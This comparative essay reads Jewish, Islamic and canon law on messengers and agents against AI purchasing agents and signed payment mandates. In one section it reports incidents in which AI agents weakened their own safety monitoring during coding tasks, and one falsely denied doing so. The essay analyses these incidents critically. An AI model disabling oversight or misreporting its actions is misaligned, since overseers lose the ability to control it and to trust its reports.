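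A fully competent adult can also be a mere carrier, if that is the job he has been given. The Online Handbook for Jewish AI Ethics includes a Talmudic story (Gittin 29b) about a man who gave someone a bill of divorce to deliver. The messenger said he didn't know the wife, so the husband told him to take it to Abba bar Minyumi, who knew her. Abba was not there, so three eminent rabbis told the messenger to transfer his task to them, and they would give Abba the document when he came. Rav Safra objected that the messenger had no authority to carry out the divorce, only to bring the document to Abba, so he had no such task to transfer. The three were embarrassed, though in another version in the Talmud, Rav Safra was the one who was mistaken. Karo's code follows the stricter view, and if such a carrier gives the document to the wife himself, it is doubtful whether she is divorced.

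Whether a helper is an instrument therefore depends on the task as well as on the helper. A carrier needs no legal capacity, but he has no power to improvise when the plan fails.

### When a child does exactly as told

In the divorce cases a competent person finishes the act for the sender, but another part of the Mishnah deals with a sender who has no competent person to do this. A householder forgets that a coin belongs to the Temple and sends someone to buy something with it. Using consecrated property by mistake is an offence called *me'ilah*, and the offender must repay the Temple and bring a sacrifice.

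According to *Mishnayos Meilah Perek 6 Mishnah 2*, a householder who sends a helper to spend a consecrated coin commits the offence of misusing Temple property, even if the helper is a deaf-mute, an "imbecile" or a minor, provided that the helper does as told. If the helper buys something else, the shopkeeper commits the offence when he spends the coin. Such a helper is never liable, whereas a competent agent who departs from his instructions can be.

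*Me'ila 21a-b* (2019) explains why a competent agent can make his principal liable here, although in general nobody can commit a wrong through an agent. The usual rule is based on the idea that the agent should have obeyed God rather than the person who sent him, which makes little sense for an offence that people can commit only by accident. But this doesn't explain the case of the child, who is not an agent.

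The rabbis of the Talmud asked how a helper who cannot be a legal agent can still produce a legal effect for the sender (Me'ilah 21a). Rabbi Elazar compared such helpers to a vat of olives. In Jewish law, food can become ritually impure only after it has been wetted by a liquid that its owner wanted there. Moisture that olives give off in the vat meets this condition, while moisture in the harvesting basket does not. The vat has no intentions, but what happens inside it has legal effect because the owner wanted it. Rabbi Yohanan instead compared a child sent as a helper to an elephant or monkey that carries an eruv.

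Rabbi Elazar's comparison seems to fit better. The eruv needs a competent receiver who acts for the sender, but the shopkeeper takes the coin on his own account. The purchase is connected to the householder only because it matched his instructions. The rule only makes the householder liable for an offence, so it doesn't follow that a child could acquire property or a contractual right for him in the same way.

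### Messenger and wakil in Islamic law

Muslim jurists similarly distinguished a wakil from a messenger, or *rasul*. Under Article 1450 of the Majalla, a messenger conveys one person's words to another and takes no part in the transaction. Suppose a man sends someone to tell a horse dealer that he wants a certain horse. The dealer names his price and sends the horse back with the messenger. If the man accepts, the sale is between him and the dealer. If the man had instead told his helper to buy a horse, and the helper had picked one and agreed a price, the helper would have been a wakil.

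Unlike an adult wakil (agent) in Hanafi law, a messenger never owes the seller the price. Hanafi jurists treated a messenger much like a letter, and a letter like speech. An offer sent either way takes effect where it arrives, and the recipient must accept it in the sitting in which he reads or hears it.

The distinction removes some of the obstacles that Almajid found to contracts made by software. If the software only carries the users' words, the users do exchange an offer and an acceptance, and it no longer matters that the software can't be a wakil. In these terms, the robot in Al-Rifai's wedding ruling is a messenger.

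Canon law would not accept that wedding. Canon 1104 requires the bride and groom to be present together, in person or by proxy, so a groom cannot marry by sending his consent in a letter.

### Three tasks for an AI agent

Nevins infers a general rule from the elephant and divorce cases. If a person bound by the commandments both begins and completes an act, a non-human "might be permitted" to carry out a step in the middle. He states the rule cautiously and derives it from ritual acts, which he thinks require a higher standard of agency than business does. Applying it to everyday errands is an analogy, but if he is right about the standards, the rule should hold at least as well there.

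Suppose a user writes "I accept your offer of $400 for the desk" and tells an AI agent to send it. If the AI agent finds the seller's address and sends the message unchanged, it is a messenger, and the acceptance is the user's own. If it sends the message to the wrong person, it is like an elephant that wandered off, and the seller has received no acceptance. But suppose the user had accepted "if you can deliver by Friday", and the AI agent edits out that condition to sound friendlier. The seller then receives an acceptance that the user never gave. By analogy with the child who bought the wrong thing, it shouldn't count as the user's.

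Suppose an AI agent fills in an insurance application, and the user reads it and presses "submit". The AI agent has done much more than an elephant, because it chose the answers. But the answers had no legal force until the user adopted them, so a responsible person both began and completed the act. Nevins's rule fits this arrangement best. The fit is weaker if the user approves forty answers in two seconds without reading them. The man who received the eruv had to physically put the food down, whereas a user who clicks without looking performs the last step only in form. The rabbinic cases don't settle whether that is enough.

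Now suppose the user says, "Get me a desk for under $400." The AI agent bargains with a seller, agrees to pay $380 with no right of return, and pays. The user began this act, but nobody on the user's side completed it, as when the elephant puts the food down by itself. The case of the Temple coin does not help, because the AI agent followed the user's instruction on price but had no instruction on returns. Islamic law gives much the same result, because settling the terms is the work of a wakil, and the AI agent lacks the capacity to be one.

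The instrument account can allow an instrument to choose how to get somewhere, but not what its sender agrees to. An elephant carrying an eruv decides which way to walk around a fallen tree, and no rabbi thought this invalidated the eruv. The elephant's route had no bearing on where the sender would legally reside, whereas the right of return is part of the contract itself.

Whether an AI agent is an instrument depends on how much the user leaves it to decide, not on how clever it is. If the user says, "Buy this desk from this shop at the listed price, on the shop's standard terms," the AI agent may have to solve many problems on the website, but the user has fixed every term. The same software could be an instrument for that errand and something else for the next one. But people use capable AI agents largely to avoid spelling everything out, so the errands they most want to hand over are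 often the ones where the AI agent is least like an instrument.

Nevins also discusses how Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, distinguished two kinds of working animal. A man who ploughs with a yoked animal on the Sabbath has done the ploughing himself, because he controls the animal as a craftsman controls a tool. A loaded donkey walks on its own, even if it pays some attention to its driver. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, suggested in 2018 that a self-driving car might resemble the donkey, since it stops, turns and changes route without anyone directly controlling it.

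Nahmanides was explaining liability for Sabbath labour, not contracts, but the distinction helps explain the desk. A donkey can carry an eruv because the legally significant act is done by the person who receives the food. When an AI agent closes a deal alone, its own act is the significant one, so the user would need the kind of control a ploughman has over a yoked animal. An AI agent that bargains is closer to the donkey than to the yoked animal. Nevins himself classed AI as a tool in 2019, reasoning that machines mostly followed predetermined rules and could not refuse orders within their operating limits. That describes current AI agents poorly, since they plan their own steps and sometimes decline requests.

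The user can avoid the difficulty by having the AI agent report the $380 price and the no-returns term before it pays. If he accepts them, the AI agent is again carrying words between two people making their own contract.

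## How far an agent's authority reaches

A user who asks an AI agent to buy a desk for under $400 hasn't mentioned the right to return it. Every mandate has gaps like this, and human agents have to fill them too. Jewish, Islamic and canon law all have rules for interpreting a mandate that determine what an agent may do without asking the principal again.

### Jewish law: sent to improve, not to impair

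In Jewish law, a few spoken words are enough to appoint an agent, so many mandates are short and leave gaps. *The Agency Relationship*, a Hebrew and English text of Maimonides' first chapter on agents, shows that he fills them by reading an unspoken condition into every appointment: "I sent you to improve my position, not to impair it."

This condition makes the law stricter for agents than for people trading on their own account. When people trade movable goods for themselves, Jewish law gives a remedy for a bad price only if the price was off by at least a sixth, and for land it gives none. But if an agent misjudges the value of a cow or a field by any amount, the principal may cancel the sale, because he hasn't authorised the agent to accept even a small loss that he could have accepted himself.

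The condition also covers other terms. An agent who buys land without the seller's guarantee against rival claims has impaired the principal's position, even if the price is good. By analogy, a desk bought with no right of return might fail the test if desks normally come with one.

Within that condition, Maimonides lets the agent decide how to do the job. An agent told only to "sell my field" may sell it whole or in a hundred lots, but an instruction to sell it to one person is binding. Rabbenu Tam thought the agent's choice must not create work for the principal, so the agent could sell a hundred lots only if the principal didn't have to draw up the deeds. An agent also doesn't have to take every possible precaution. A man told to carry money to a creditor need not pay in front of witnesses unless the principal asked for them.

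A principal can give up the protection by appointing the agent "for better or worse". The agent's bargains then bind the principal even if the agent sells a field worth a hundred dinars for one dinar, or pays a hundred for a field worth one. A principal might accept this because an agent may otherwise have to pay for an honest mistake, and some people would refuse the job on those terms. Joshua Falk, who wrote a commentary on Karo's code in the early seventeenth century, thought the clause excused bad judgment but not wilful disobedience of a specific instruction.

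Under *Sheluchin veShuttafin Chapter 3*, also from Maimonides' code, a principal who wants an agent to recover his property in court must write a power of attorney, since speech alone is not enough, and confirm it with a *kinyan*, a formal act that makes a transfer or commitment binding. Without the document, the defendant can refuse to deal with the agent because his dispute is with the principal.

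Even with the document, the agent can pursue the claim but can't give up any of it. According to *Power of Attorney*, which sets out the same chapter, it has no effect if he waives the debt, sells the disputed article to the defendant, excuses the defendant from an oath or settles for part of the money. The principal can again reply that he sent the agent to improve his position. But if the principal appointed the agent for better or worse, even a waiver of the whole debt is binding.

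### Islamic law: custom and the market price

Article 1456 of the Majalla, in the English text *agency terms of the islamic jurisprudence*, distinguishes an absolute appointment, which has no conditions, from several restricted ones. Under a restricted appointment, a man might tell his agent to sell a horse if a certain merchant comes to town, to sell some animals in April, or to sell a watch for a thousand piastres.

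An absolute mandate to sell a horse still concerns only the horse. A general mandate, such as "you are my agent in all affairs", is much wider. Ahmad and Khan (2022) report in *The Notion of ‘Wakalah’ in Pre-Modern Islamic Jurisprudence* that Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists consider such a mandate void because nobody can tell what it covers, and this uncertainty (*gharar*) might ruin the principal. Maliki and Hanafi jurists accept it, but the prevailing Hanafi opinion, held by the school's founder Abu Hanifa, excludes gifts, divorce, the freeing of slaves and charitable endowments. His student Muhammad al-Shaybani excluded only divorce. AAOIFI's standard lets a general agent dispose of any kind of asset, provided he respects the principal's interest and customary practice.

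Even a mandate for one purchase can be too vague to be valid. Under Article 1468, a principal may ask for "a horse", but for cloth he must state the kind and either the sort or the price, unless he makes the agency general by telling the agent to buy whatever cloth the agent thinks fit. For a house, he must name the district and the price.

Custom determines much of the rest. An agent sent for milk should buy the kind people in the district use, and one sent in spring for a goat-hair cloak should buy it in time for that summer. The quality must also suit the principal, so an agent for a man who hires out horses can't buy him an Arab horse for twenty thousand piastres.

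If the principal hasn't named a price, the agent may pay the market value or slightly more. Hanafi jurists commonly set the limit at a twentieth above market value for ordinary goods, a tenth for animals and a fifth for land. But the agent may not overpay at all for things with a fixed and well-known price, such as bread and meat. Eggs probably fall into this category, in which case the neighbour had no authority to pay thirty-one dollars for a carton unless scarcity had raised the market value that high.

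Under the Majalla, an agent who sells has far more freedom than one who buys. Article 1494 allows an agent with an absolute power of sale to accept any price he thinks fit, "whether great or small". This follows Abu Hanifa, whereas his two leading students would have held the agent to roughly the market price. The usual reason for being stricter about buying is that an agent who overpaid for a horse might have bought it for himself, regretted it, and then pretended he had bought it for his principal.

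### Agents on both sides of a sale

Suspicion also explains the rules on self-dealing. Under the Majalla, an agent appointed to buy can't sell his own goods to the principal, and an agent appointed to sell can't buy the principal's goods. Such a sale is invalid whatever the price. If an agent sent to buy a particular thing announces that he has bought it for himself, it still belongs to the principal, unless he paid more than the principal's price or the principal was there when he said so.

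An agent also can't ordinarily sell to people whose testimony in his favour a court would reject, mainly his parents, children and wife, unless they pay more than the property is worth. If the principal has told him to sell to anyone he thinks fit, he can sell to them at the market price. The Majalla has no similar exception for sales to the agent himself.

The other two traditions have similar rules for people who manage communal property. In the Talmud, charity collectors with surplus copper coins must exchange them with other people, not with themselves, so that nobody suspects them. Canon 1298 forbids the sale or lease of Church property to the people who administer it or their close relatives without special written permission, unless the property is of little value.

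These rules are hard to maintain in Islamic banking. A customer who wants goods on credit may ask the bank to buy them and resell them to him at a profit, and the bank may appoint the same customer as its agent to make the purchase. AAOIFI recommends appointing an outsider but permits the bank to appoint the customer. Ahmad and Khan object that banks have taken full advantage of this permission, and that a real sale can become a subterfuge when the same person is both customer and agent.

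An AI agent has no goods of its own to sell, but the company that runs it may own a shop or earn commissions from shops. The closest parallel is the rule about relatives, because in both cases the seller's interests are too close to the agent's. By analogy, a user who says "buy it wherever you think best" might be permitting the agent to buy from the company's own shop at the market price, but not above it.

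### Canon law: broad and strict readings

The Vatican's text of Canon 138 requires a broad reading of power delegated for all cases and of the ordinary executive power attached to an office, but a strict reading of any other delegated power. Suppose a bishop authorises a priest to let one pair of cousins marry despite the Church's rule against it. The priest can't use that authority for a second pair, however similar their case. But if the bishop had authorised him to deal with all such couples in the parish, and it was unclear whether the grant covered a couple who live there only in the summer, the priest could treat them as covered.

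Under the canon, even a delegate with the narrowest grant also receives whatever he needs in order to use the power at all. The priest with a single case may therefore question the cousins and inspect their baptismal records, though the bishop mentioned neither. This doesn't cover steps that would only make the job quicker.

Even the widest grants of authority have exceptions. A vicar general, the priest who shares a bishop's executive power across the whole diocese, needs a special mandate for anything the canons assign to the diocesan bishop by name. More generally, under rule 81 of Boniface VIII's collection of legal maxims, a general grant doesn't include anything the person making it would probably not have granted if asked about it specifically.

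The rules for procurators are more formal. According to *Proxy (Canon Law)*, an oral mandate is generally enough outside court, but a procurator in a trial needs a special written mandate signed by the principal. Canon 1484 requires him to present it before he starts work, although a judge may temporarily admit him without it to keep a right from lapsing.

A procurator's mandate covers the ordinary conduct of the case, such as filing documents and answering the other side. Under canon 1485, the procurator needs a further special mandate to abandon the action, withdraw steps already taken in it, settle the dispute or submit it to arbitration.

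### Why settling a case needs express words

Canon 1485 closely resembles Maimonides' rule on settlements, and the Hanafi list of gifts, divorces, freed slaves and endowments is similar. In each tradition, an agent has implied authority to take the ordinary steps of a task, but the principal must expressly authorize some more serious ones.

The excluded acts mostly give up something of the principal's without a return that anyone could measure against a market. A gift brings in nothing. A settlement may be an excellent idea, but whether half the money now is better than a chance of all of it next year depends on how patient the principal is and how badly he needs the cash. An agent can't look these things up as he could the price of wheat. Irreversibility doesn't fully explain the exclusions, because selling a field can be just as final as settling a lawsuit, and an agent told to sell a field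 may sell it.

The systems also disagree about what wording is enough to authorise an agent to take a serious step. For Maimonides, the phrase "for better or worse" lets an attorney waive an entire debt. Canon law requires the principal to authorise the settlement specifically, and under Abu Hanifa's rule no general phrase allows an agent to divorce the principal's wife. The Jewish rule is thus based on the principal knowing what he might lose under a sweeping clause. The other two are based on the assumption that people who sign such clauses haven't thought of everything, which is probably safer to assume about someone setting up an AI agent.

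### Signed mandates for AI agents

Payment companies now use the legal term "mandate". In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets AI agents pay for things with proof that the user authorised the payment. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, describes the protocol's mandates as a record of who may do what, for whom and within what limits. Google has since handed AP2 to the alliance, whose working groups will continue work on the standard, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The alliance has also received Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard for proving what a user approved.

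AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the AI agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Either can be open, which means it sets limits in advance, or closed, which means it authorises one finalised purchase.

In one of the protocol's examples, a user wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The AI agent first repeats back its interpretation of the request. The user approves this on a "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional software with no language model involved, and confirms it with a fingerprint or something similar. This creates two open mandates that contain the limits and are tied to that AI agent's cryptographic key.

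Suppose the price falls to $95 a week later. The shop signs the order, and the AI agent signs closed mandates for it. Software at the shop and at the payment companies then checks the limits relevant to each of them and can refuse the purchase. The AI agent can reuse an open mandate only after receiving a rejection for the first attempt, which prevents it from buying the shoes twice. The protocol also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

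If the user is present, the AI agent shows them the finished order and they approve it directly. This is the same as the messenger arrangement in the Majalla, except that it leaves a better record.

An open mandate is much like a restricted wakala. The thousand-piastre limit on the watch and the $100 limit on the shoes both restrict the price the agent may agree to. A Hanafi agent sent for milk could rely on local custom, but the protocol's designers distrust implied authority far more than the jurists did. One of the designers' principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", and each new kind of limit must come with a procedure that software can follow to check it. Another of the protocol's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but somebody has to turn "close" into a list of rows before the shop's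 software can use it.

The signature solves a problem that Maimonides also discussed. Suppose a creditor writes to his debtor, asking him to send the money with Levi. If the debtor recognises the creditor's handwriting and pays Levi, he owes nothing more, even if the money never arrives. If he doesn't recognise the handwriting, he pays at his own risk, even if the letter contains secret signs that only the two of them know. A card number is like a secret sign, since anyone who has learned it can use it, while a signed mandate is closer to the handwriting. Similarly, in canon law, anyone who claims to be a delegate must prove it (canon 131).

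A valid signature shows that the user approved certain limits, and the check shows that the purchase fell within them, but neither shows that the purchase was sensible. If the man with the broken leg signs an open mandate for a dozen eggs at up to $40, a $31.43 carton passes every check. Maimonides would presumably still let him object that he had sent the AI agent to improve his position, because setting a price ceiling doesn't mean accepting every deal below it.

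The protocol has no general rule against self-dealing either. One company may fill several or all of the roles in a transaction, so the firm that runs the AI agent could also be the shop. It would then have to carry out the checks for every role it fills.

AP2 is one of several competing systems. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing its own way for companies in a card payment to find out what a consumer authorised an AI agent to do. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will.

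### When an AI agent finds permission that nobody gave

Payment mandates cover purchases, but AI agents also do work for which nobody has listed the limits. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent incidents in which AI agents running on its models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while doing other tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be an example of what it calls "benign" over-persistence, but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

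None of the three traditions has ruled on a case like this, but their rules for reading instructions can be applied by analogy. Canon 138 gives the clearest answer. Authority for a one-off task is read strictly, though it includes whatever the task requires. A programmer can normally finish a coding job with the monitoring left on, so the instructions didn't include permission to weaken it. Standing authority over the whole system would be a harder case, because canon 138 would then favour a broad reading. Even then, rule 81 would exclude any step that OpenAI wouldn't have agreed to if asked, and a company that installs a safety monitor presumably wouldn't have agreed to this one.

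A Hanafi jurist would ask what people customarily mean by such an instruction. Telling a babysitter to keep the house quiet, for example, doesn't customarily give permission to take the battery out of the smoke alarm. The rules on self-dealing are also relevant, because the monitoring was there to watch AI agents. An agent who removes a check on his own conduct is much like one who sells to himself. The Majalla makes such a sale invalid whether or not the agent meant to cheat, so on this analogy the AI agents lacked authority even if their motives were benign.

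In Jewish law, Maimonides' rule depends on the result, so a sale at the wrong price can be cancelled even if the agent made an honest mistake. An agent therefore couldn't defend himself by saying he thought that getting the job done would improve the principal's position. The clause "for better or worse" probably wouldn't help either, because it makes a principal accept a bad outcome of the task he assigned, and nobody had assigned the AI agents the task of weakening the monitoring.

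So this wasn't a close case under any of the three systems. The AI agents had apparently noticed the question and answered it wrongly, and a better rule of interpretation is of limited use to an agent that misapplies it. One remedy is to train AI agents to stop and ask when they notice such a question, and another is to put the safeguard outside their control. AP2 takes the second approach for payments. It treats the AI agent itself as a potential attacker and runs the checks in conventional code.

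### What a broad mandate costs

An AI agent that asks before every step isn't much use, so users have good reason to grant broad mandates. The main drawback is that they lose the right to complain about a bad bargain. Suppose a user signs an open mandate for concert tickets at up to $1,000, and the AI agent pays $990 for tickets that others are buying for $300. The seller can use the signed mandate as evidence that the user authorized the purchase, although the same mandate would have protected the user if the agent had paid $1,100.

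The Shafi'i and Hanbali rule would protect users who grant too much authority by making an "all my affairs" mandate void. But the AI agent would then have no authority even to buy groceries, and shops that had dealt with it in good faith would have no valid sale. AAOIFI's rule seems more workable, since it accepts the general mandate but requires the agent to act in the principal's interest and follow custom. For software, this might mean that the AI agent has standing authority for ordinary purchases but needs separate approval for gifts, waivers, settlements and any change to its own supervision.

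Payment software can't easily check whether a purchase was in someone's interest, but it could check the price. A limit of, say, 5% above what other buyers have recently paid would be closer to the old Hanafi rule than a fixed sum is, and it would have stopped the purchase of the $990 tickets.

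## What happens when an agent departs from instructions

An agent can understand his instructions and still depart from them. The goods he was sent to buy may have sold out, or he may see a bargain his principal did not foresee. Jurists then have to decide whether his act binds the principal and who takes the profit or loss.

Suppose a baker tells an AI agent to buy 100 kg of wheat flour at no more than $2 a kilo. It might do any of these things:

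- (a) pay $1.80 a kilo
- (b) pay $2.20 a kilo
- (c) spend the $200 on barley flour, which later gains or loses value
- (d) get 200 kg for $200 from a wholesaler who is clearing a warehouse, and resell half of it for $200

In the last case, the baker ends up with her flour and all her money back, although she never told the AI agent to buy so much or to sell anything. The old rules concern human agents, so applying them to the baker's AI agent means setting aside the doubts about whether software can be an agent.

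### Jewish law: adding to an instruction and disregarding it

Some of the Mishnah's clearest cases involve *me'ilah*, the misuse of Temple property, where the rabbis had to decide whose act the misuse was. In *Mishnayos Meilah Perek 6 Mishnah 1*, a householder tells his agent to serve meat to the guests, and the agent serves liver. Neither knows that the food belongs to the Temple. Only the agent is liable, because serving liver was his own idea.

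The householder might instead tell the agent to give each guest one piece of meat. The agent tells them to take two each, and they take three. The householder is then liable for the first piece, the agent for the second and the guests for the third. Obadiah of Bartenura, a fifteenth-century commentator, adds that the agent is liable only if he offers the second piece as his own idea, not if he offers it in the householder's name.

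A householder's unspoken wishes don't affect his liability. If he tells the agent to fetch something from the window and the agent does, the householder is liable even if he says he meant the chest.

In *Mishnayos Meilah Perek 6 Mishnah 4*, a householder gives an agent two small coins and asks for an etrog, the citron used at the festival of Sukkot. The agent spends one coin on an etrog and the other on a pomegranate. Both men are liable, since the householder asked for the etrog and the agent chose to buy the pomegranate. Rabbi Yehuda disagrees, arguing that the householder could say, "I wanted a large etrog, and you brought me a small, poor one."

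Bartenura assumes that the agent had found a bargain, an etrog worth two coins for the price of one. On the majority view, the householder therefore got what he had paid for. Rabbi Yehuda answered that an agent who could get such a bargain should have spent both coins at the same rate and brought back an etrog worth four. According to the Talmudic discussion on Sefaria, he conceded the point for legumes, which sold at a set price, so spending more would not have got a better deal. The law doesn't follow Rabbi Yehuda, but he was right to see a problem when an agent saves money and then decides how to spend it, because that choice belonged to the principal.

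Maimonides applies a similar distinction to land. In *The Agency Relationship*, a principal tells his agent to sell a plot big enough to sow one se'ah of grain, and the agent sells a plot twice that size. The agent has added to his instructions, so the buyer gets only the smaller plot. But if the principal tells him to sell the larger plot and he sells only half of it, he has disregarded his instructions and the buyer gets nothing.

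Selling too little is worse than selling too much, which may seem strange. The rabbis of the Talmud considered the defence that an agent who sells too little does the owner a favour. If the owner turns out not to need the money, he still has half his land, whereas he couldn't have reversed a sale of all of it. The owner might reply that he doesn't want the trouble of several deeds of sale. The Talmud leaves the question open, and Maimonides decided it for the owner. The agent's reasoning is sensible, but it ignores the extra trouble for the owner.

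### Barley instead of wheat

Maimonides also discusses an agent who receives money to buy wheat but buys barley instead. The agent bears any loss on the barley, and any profit belongs to the principal.

In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 102*, the rabbis discuss two early teachings about an agent who departs from instructions. Under both he bears any loss, but under one he keeps any profit and under the other he shares it with the principal. Rabbi Yohanan connected this difference to a dispute about a dyer who is given wool to dye red and dyes it black. Rabbi Meir had ruled that the dyer must pay for the wool, which Rabbi Yohanan took to mean that changing the job made the wool the dyer's own. In Rabbi Yehuda's view, it still belonged to the customer. Rabbi Elazar thought that Rabbi Meir could have accepted both teachings, because a man who wants wheat to eat has no use for barley, while a man who wants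 grain to resell mainly cares about the profit.

According to Dafyomi.co.il's *A Shali'ach Who Deviated*, the eleventh-century codifier Isaac Alfasi allowed the agent a share of the gain only if the money was for a partnership. Otherwise, the principal gets the whole gain, even if he wanted wheat for food.

This is hard on an honest agent, who can lose by departing from his instructions but can't gain. It does, however, remove an agent's main reason to speculate with other people's money, which is the chance to keep the profits.

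Some rabbis in the Land of Israel laughed at Rabbi Yohanan's explanation. They asked who had told the seller to transfer his grain to the owner of the money, since as far as the seller knew, he was dealing with the agent. Rabbi Abbahu answered that an agent who buys what he was told to buy is like the customer's own hand, so the seller needn't know about the customer. This reasoning doesn't apply when the agent buys something else.

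Maimonides' rule in *Who May Serve as an Agent* also depends on what the seller knows. If the agent has said that he is acting for someone else, departing from his instructions cancels the sale, even if the goods have changed hands. If he hasn't said so, the sale stands, and he must settle with his principal.

For example, an owner tells a broker not to sell an article for less than 100 zuz, and the broker sells it for 50. If the buyer didn't know about the owner, he keeps the article and the broker pays the owner the missing 50. If the buyer knew, he has to return the article. This seems fair to buyers, since someone who knows he is dealing with an agent can ask what the agent's instructions were. If the broker sells the article for 200, all of it goes to the owner.

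An agent can sometimes repair his own mistake. Maimonides rules that an agent who bought land without the seller's guarantee against rival claims must take the land himself on those terms, then resell it to the principal with his own guarantee. By analogy, a company whose AI agent bought a desk for a customer with no right of return might have to take the desk back itself.

Rabbis went on applying these rules to everyday purchases. According to *PEH686* in the Pri Ets Haim Amsterdam Responsa, Abraham ben David Fidanque ruled in 1784 that a dress purchase was void, partly because the agent had arbitrarily changed his task.

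### Islamic law: leaving the goods with the agent

In Hanafi law, an adult agent normally owes the seller the price himself. If he makes a purchase outside his mandate, the law can therefore treat him as the buyer and leave the goods with him.

In an example from the *Ottoman Majalla* (2012), a principal tells his agent to buy a certain house for ten thousand piastres. If the agent pays more, the house belongs to the agent. If he pays less, it belongs to the principal, because under Article 1479 a departure to the principal's advantage is not a breach. The same rule applies to the timing of payment. If the agent is told to buy on credit but pays cash, he keeps the goods, but if he is told to pay cash and buys on credit, they belong to the principal.

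This leniency doesn't extend to the kind of goods. Under Article 1470, an agent who buys the wrong kind has bought for himself, "however much more advantageous" the purchase may be. Goods differ in kind if they differ in substance, purpose or manufacture, so cotton cloth can't replace linen, and barley flour presumably can't replace wheat flour. When a principal names a price limit, everyone knows which direction he would like the price to go, but there is no such scale for ranking cotton against linen.

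An agent who buys less than he was told to sometimes binds his principal. If he was sent for six measures of corn and buys three, the principal is bound by the purchase. But if he buys half a roll of cloth when he was sent for a whole one, the cloth belongs to the agent, because dividing the roll spoils it.

An agent who sells can't be left with the goods in this way, since they belong to the principal. If he accepts less than the price the principal fixed, Article 1495 makes the sale depend on the principal's ratification. If he has also delivered the goods, the principal can claim the shortfall from the agent.

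AAOIFI's standard, in IM Research's *Agency and the Act of an Uncommissioned Agent (Fodooli)*, gives the principal more choice. If the agent's departure harms the principal, even when it concerns the goods themselves, the principal may keep the contract or declare it invalid. If the agent paid more than both the principal's limit and the market price, he owes the excess over the market price. The standard's appendix, also published by IM Research, explains that holding an agent to a fixed figure might resemble a guaranteed return on capital, which would raise a suspicion of usury.

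The Majalla's rule on the wrong goods has a weakness, because it lets the agent keep a profit he made by disobeying. Malik ibn Anas, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, described an investor's partner who deliberately buys goods the investor has forbidden, making himself liable for the capital in the hope of taking all the profit. Malik let the investor either share the profit as agreed or demand his capital back. A tradition on the Shi'i website Thaqalayn has a similar rule for a trader who takes someone's capital beyond the city where he was told to stop. He bears any loss but must still share any profit.

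### Urwa's sheep and the fuduli

The leading case on beneficial departures is the report about Urwa al-Bariqi. In *Sahih al-Bukhari, Hadith 3642*, Muhammad gave Urwa a dinar to buy a sheep. Urwa bought two, sold one for a dinar, and came back with a sheep and a dinar. Muhammad blessed his trading, and people said that Urwa would have made a profit even on dust. Urwa also says in his own account, *Jami\` at-Tirmidhi 1258*, that he told Muhammad what had happened.

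Urwa's purchase of two sheep for the price of one is fairly easy to defend, but his sale of one of them is harder to defend because he had no instruction to sell anything. On the face of it, he was a fuduli, someone who acts without authority.

The schools disagree about such a sale. Hanafi and Maliki jurists consider it valid but suspended until the owner decides. Under Article 1453 of the Majalla, later ratification has the same effect as earlier authority. Lahori's *Ruling on Unauthorized Sale (Bayʿ al-Fuḍūlī)* also lists Ahmad ibn Hanbal among those who accept ratification. But Hanbali jurists report two opinions from him, and the school's prevailing view is that the sale is void. The Shafi'i school's main position is also that the sale is void, even if the owner later approves it.

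Those who consider it void rely on a hadith in which Muhammad tells Hakim ibn Hizam not to sell what he doesn't have. But Hakim also appears in a story much like Urwa's. He bought a sheep for Muhammad for one dinar, sold it for two and bought another for one. Muhammad gave the spare dinar to charity and prayed for Hakim's business. In a chapter that includes *Hadith 39048*, the ninth-century scholar Ibn Abi Shayba used this story against Abu Hanifa, who held an agent liable for selling without orders. The story is compatible with Abu Hanifa's rule if the agent is liable only when the owner refuses to approve the sale.

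Shafi'i jurists answer that Urwa had handed over the second sheep and taken the money before anyone could ratify the sale, so they suggest that he must have had wide authority from the start. Bukhari's version also has a weakness, because the narrator Shabib heard it from unnamed members of his tribe. The story is too short to settle when Urwa received permission. But it describes an errand to buy one sheep, so the Shafi'i explanation depends on a wider appointment that the report doesn't mention.

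The AAOIFI standard follows the jurists who allow ratification. The owner's approval takes effect from the date of the original deal, but it must come before either party to the contract withdraws. If the owner refuses, the deal binds the fuduli himself, unless he had said he had no authority. The appendix quotes the fifteenth-century Hanafi jurist Ibn al-Humam, who weighed the uncertainty of such a contract against its possible benefit and concluded it should be allowed but suspended.

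Jewish law has less room for approval after the fact. The Talmud discusses someone who sets aside teruma, the priests' share, from another man's crop (Bava Metzia 22a). The owner arrives and tells him he should have used the better produce. If there is better produce, the remark counts as approval and the gift is valid. However, the rabbis concluded that the owner must already have appointed him, since agency requires the principal's knowledge. The owner's later approval could settle which produce to use, but it couldn't make someone his agent retroactively.

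### Canon law: matters, persons and manner

Under canon 133 in the Vatican's text, a delegate who exceeds the limits of his mandate as to matters or persons "does not act at all". If he does the delegated task but in a different manner than the mandate specifies, the act stands unless the delegator made that manner a requirement for validity. *Canon 983* of the Eastern Code, on IntraText, has nearly the same rule.

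Suppose a bishop authorises a priest to release a man from a vow to walk to Santiago, and asks him to do it at the parish office. If the priest does it at the man's hospital bed instead, the release is valid. If he also releases the man's brother, or releases the man from a separate vow to fast, that extra release has no effect, because the bishop's authorisation didn't cover that person or that matter. Under Canon 39, conditions attached to an administrative act, a formal decision of this kind, affect its validity only if the text introduces them with "if", "unless" or "provided that".

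Canon 144 gives some protection to people who relied on a priest's authority. When there is a common error about whether someone has executive power, the Church supplies the power he lacks. A parish that reasonably takes a visiting priest to be its authorised administrator doesn't lose the benefit of what he did. The canon wouldn't necessarily help one person who had misread a delegate's mandate on their own.

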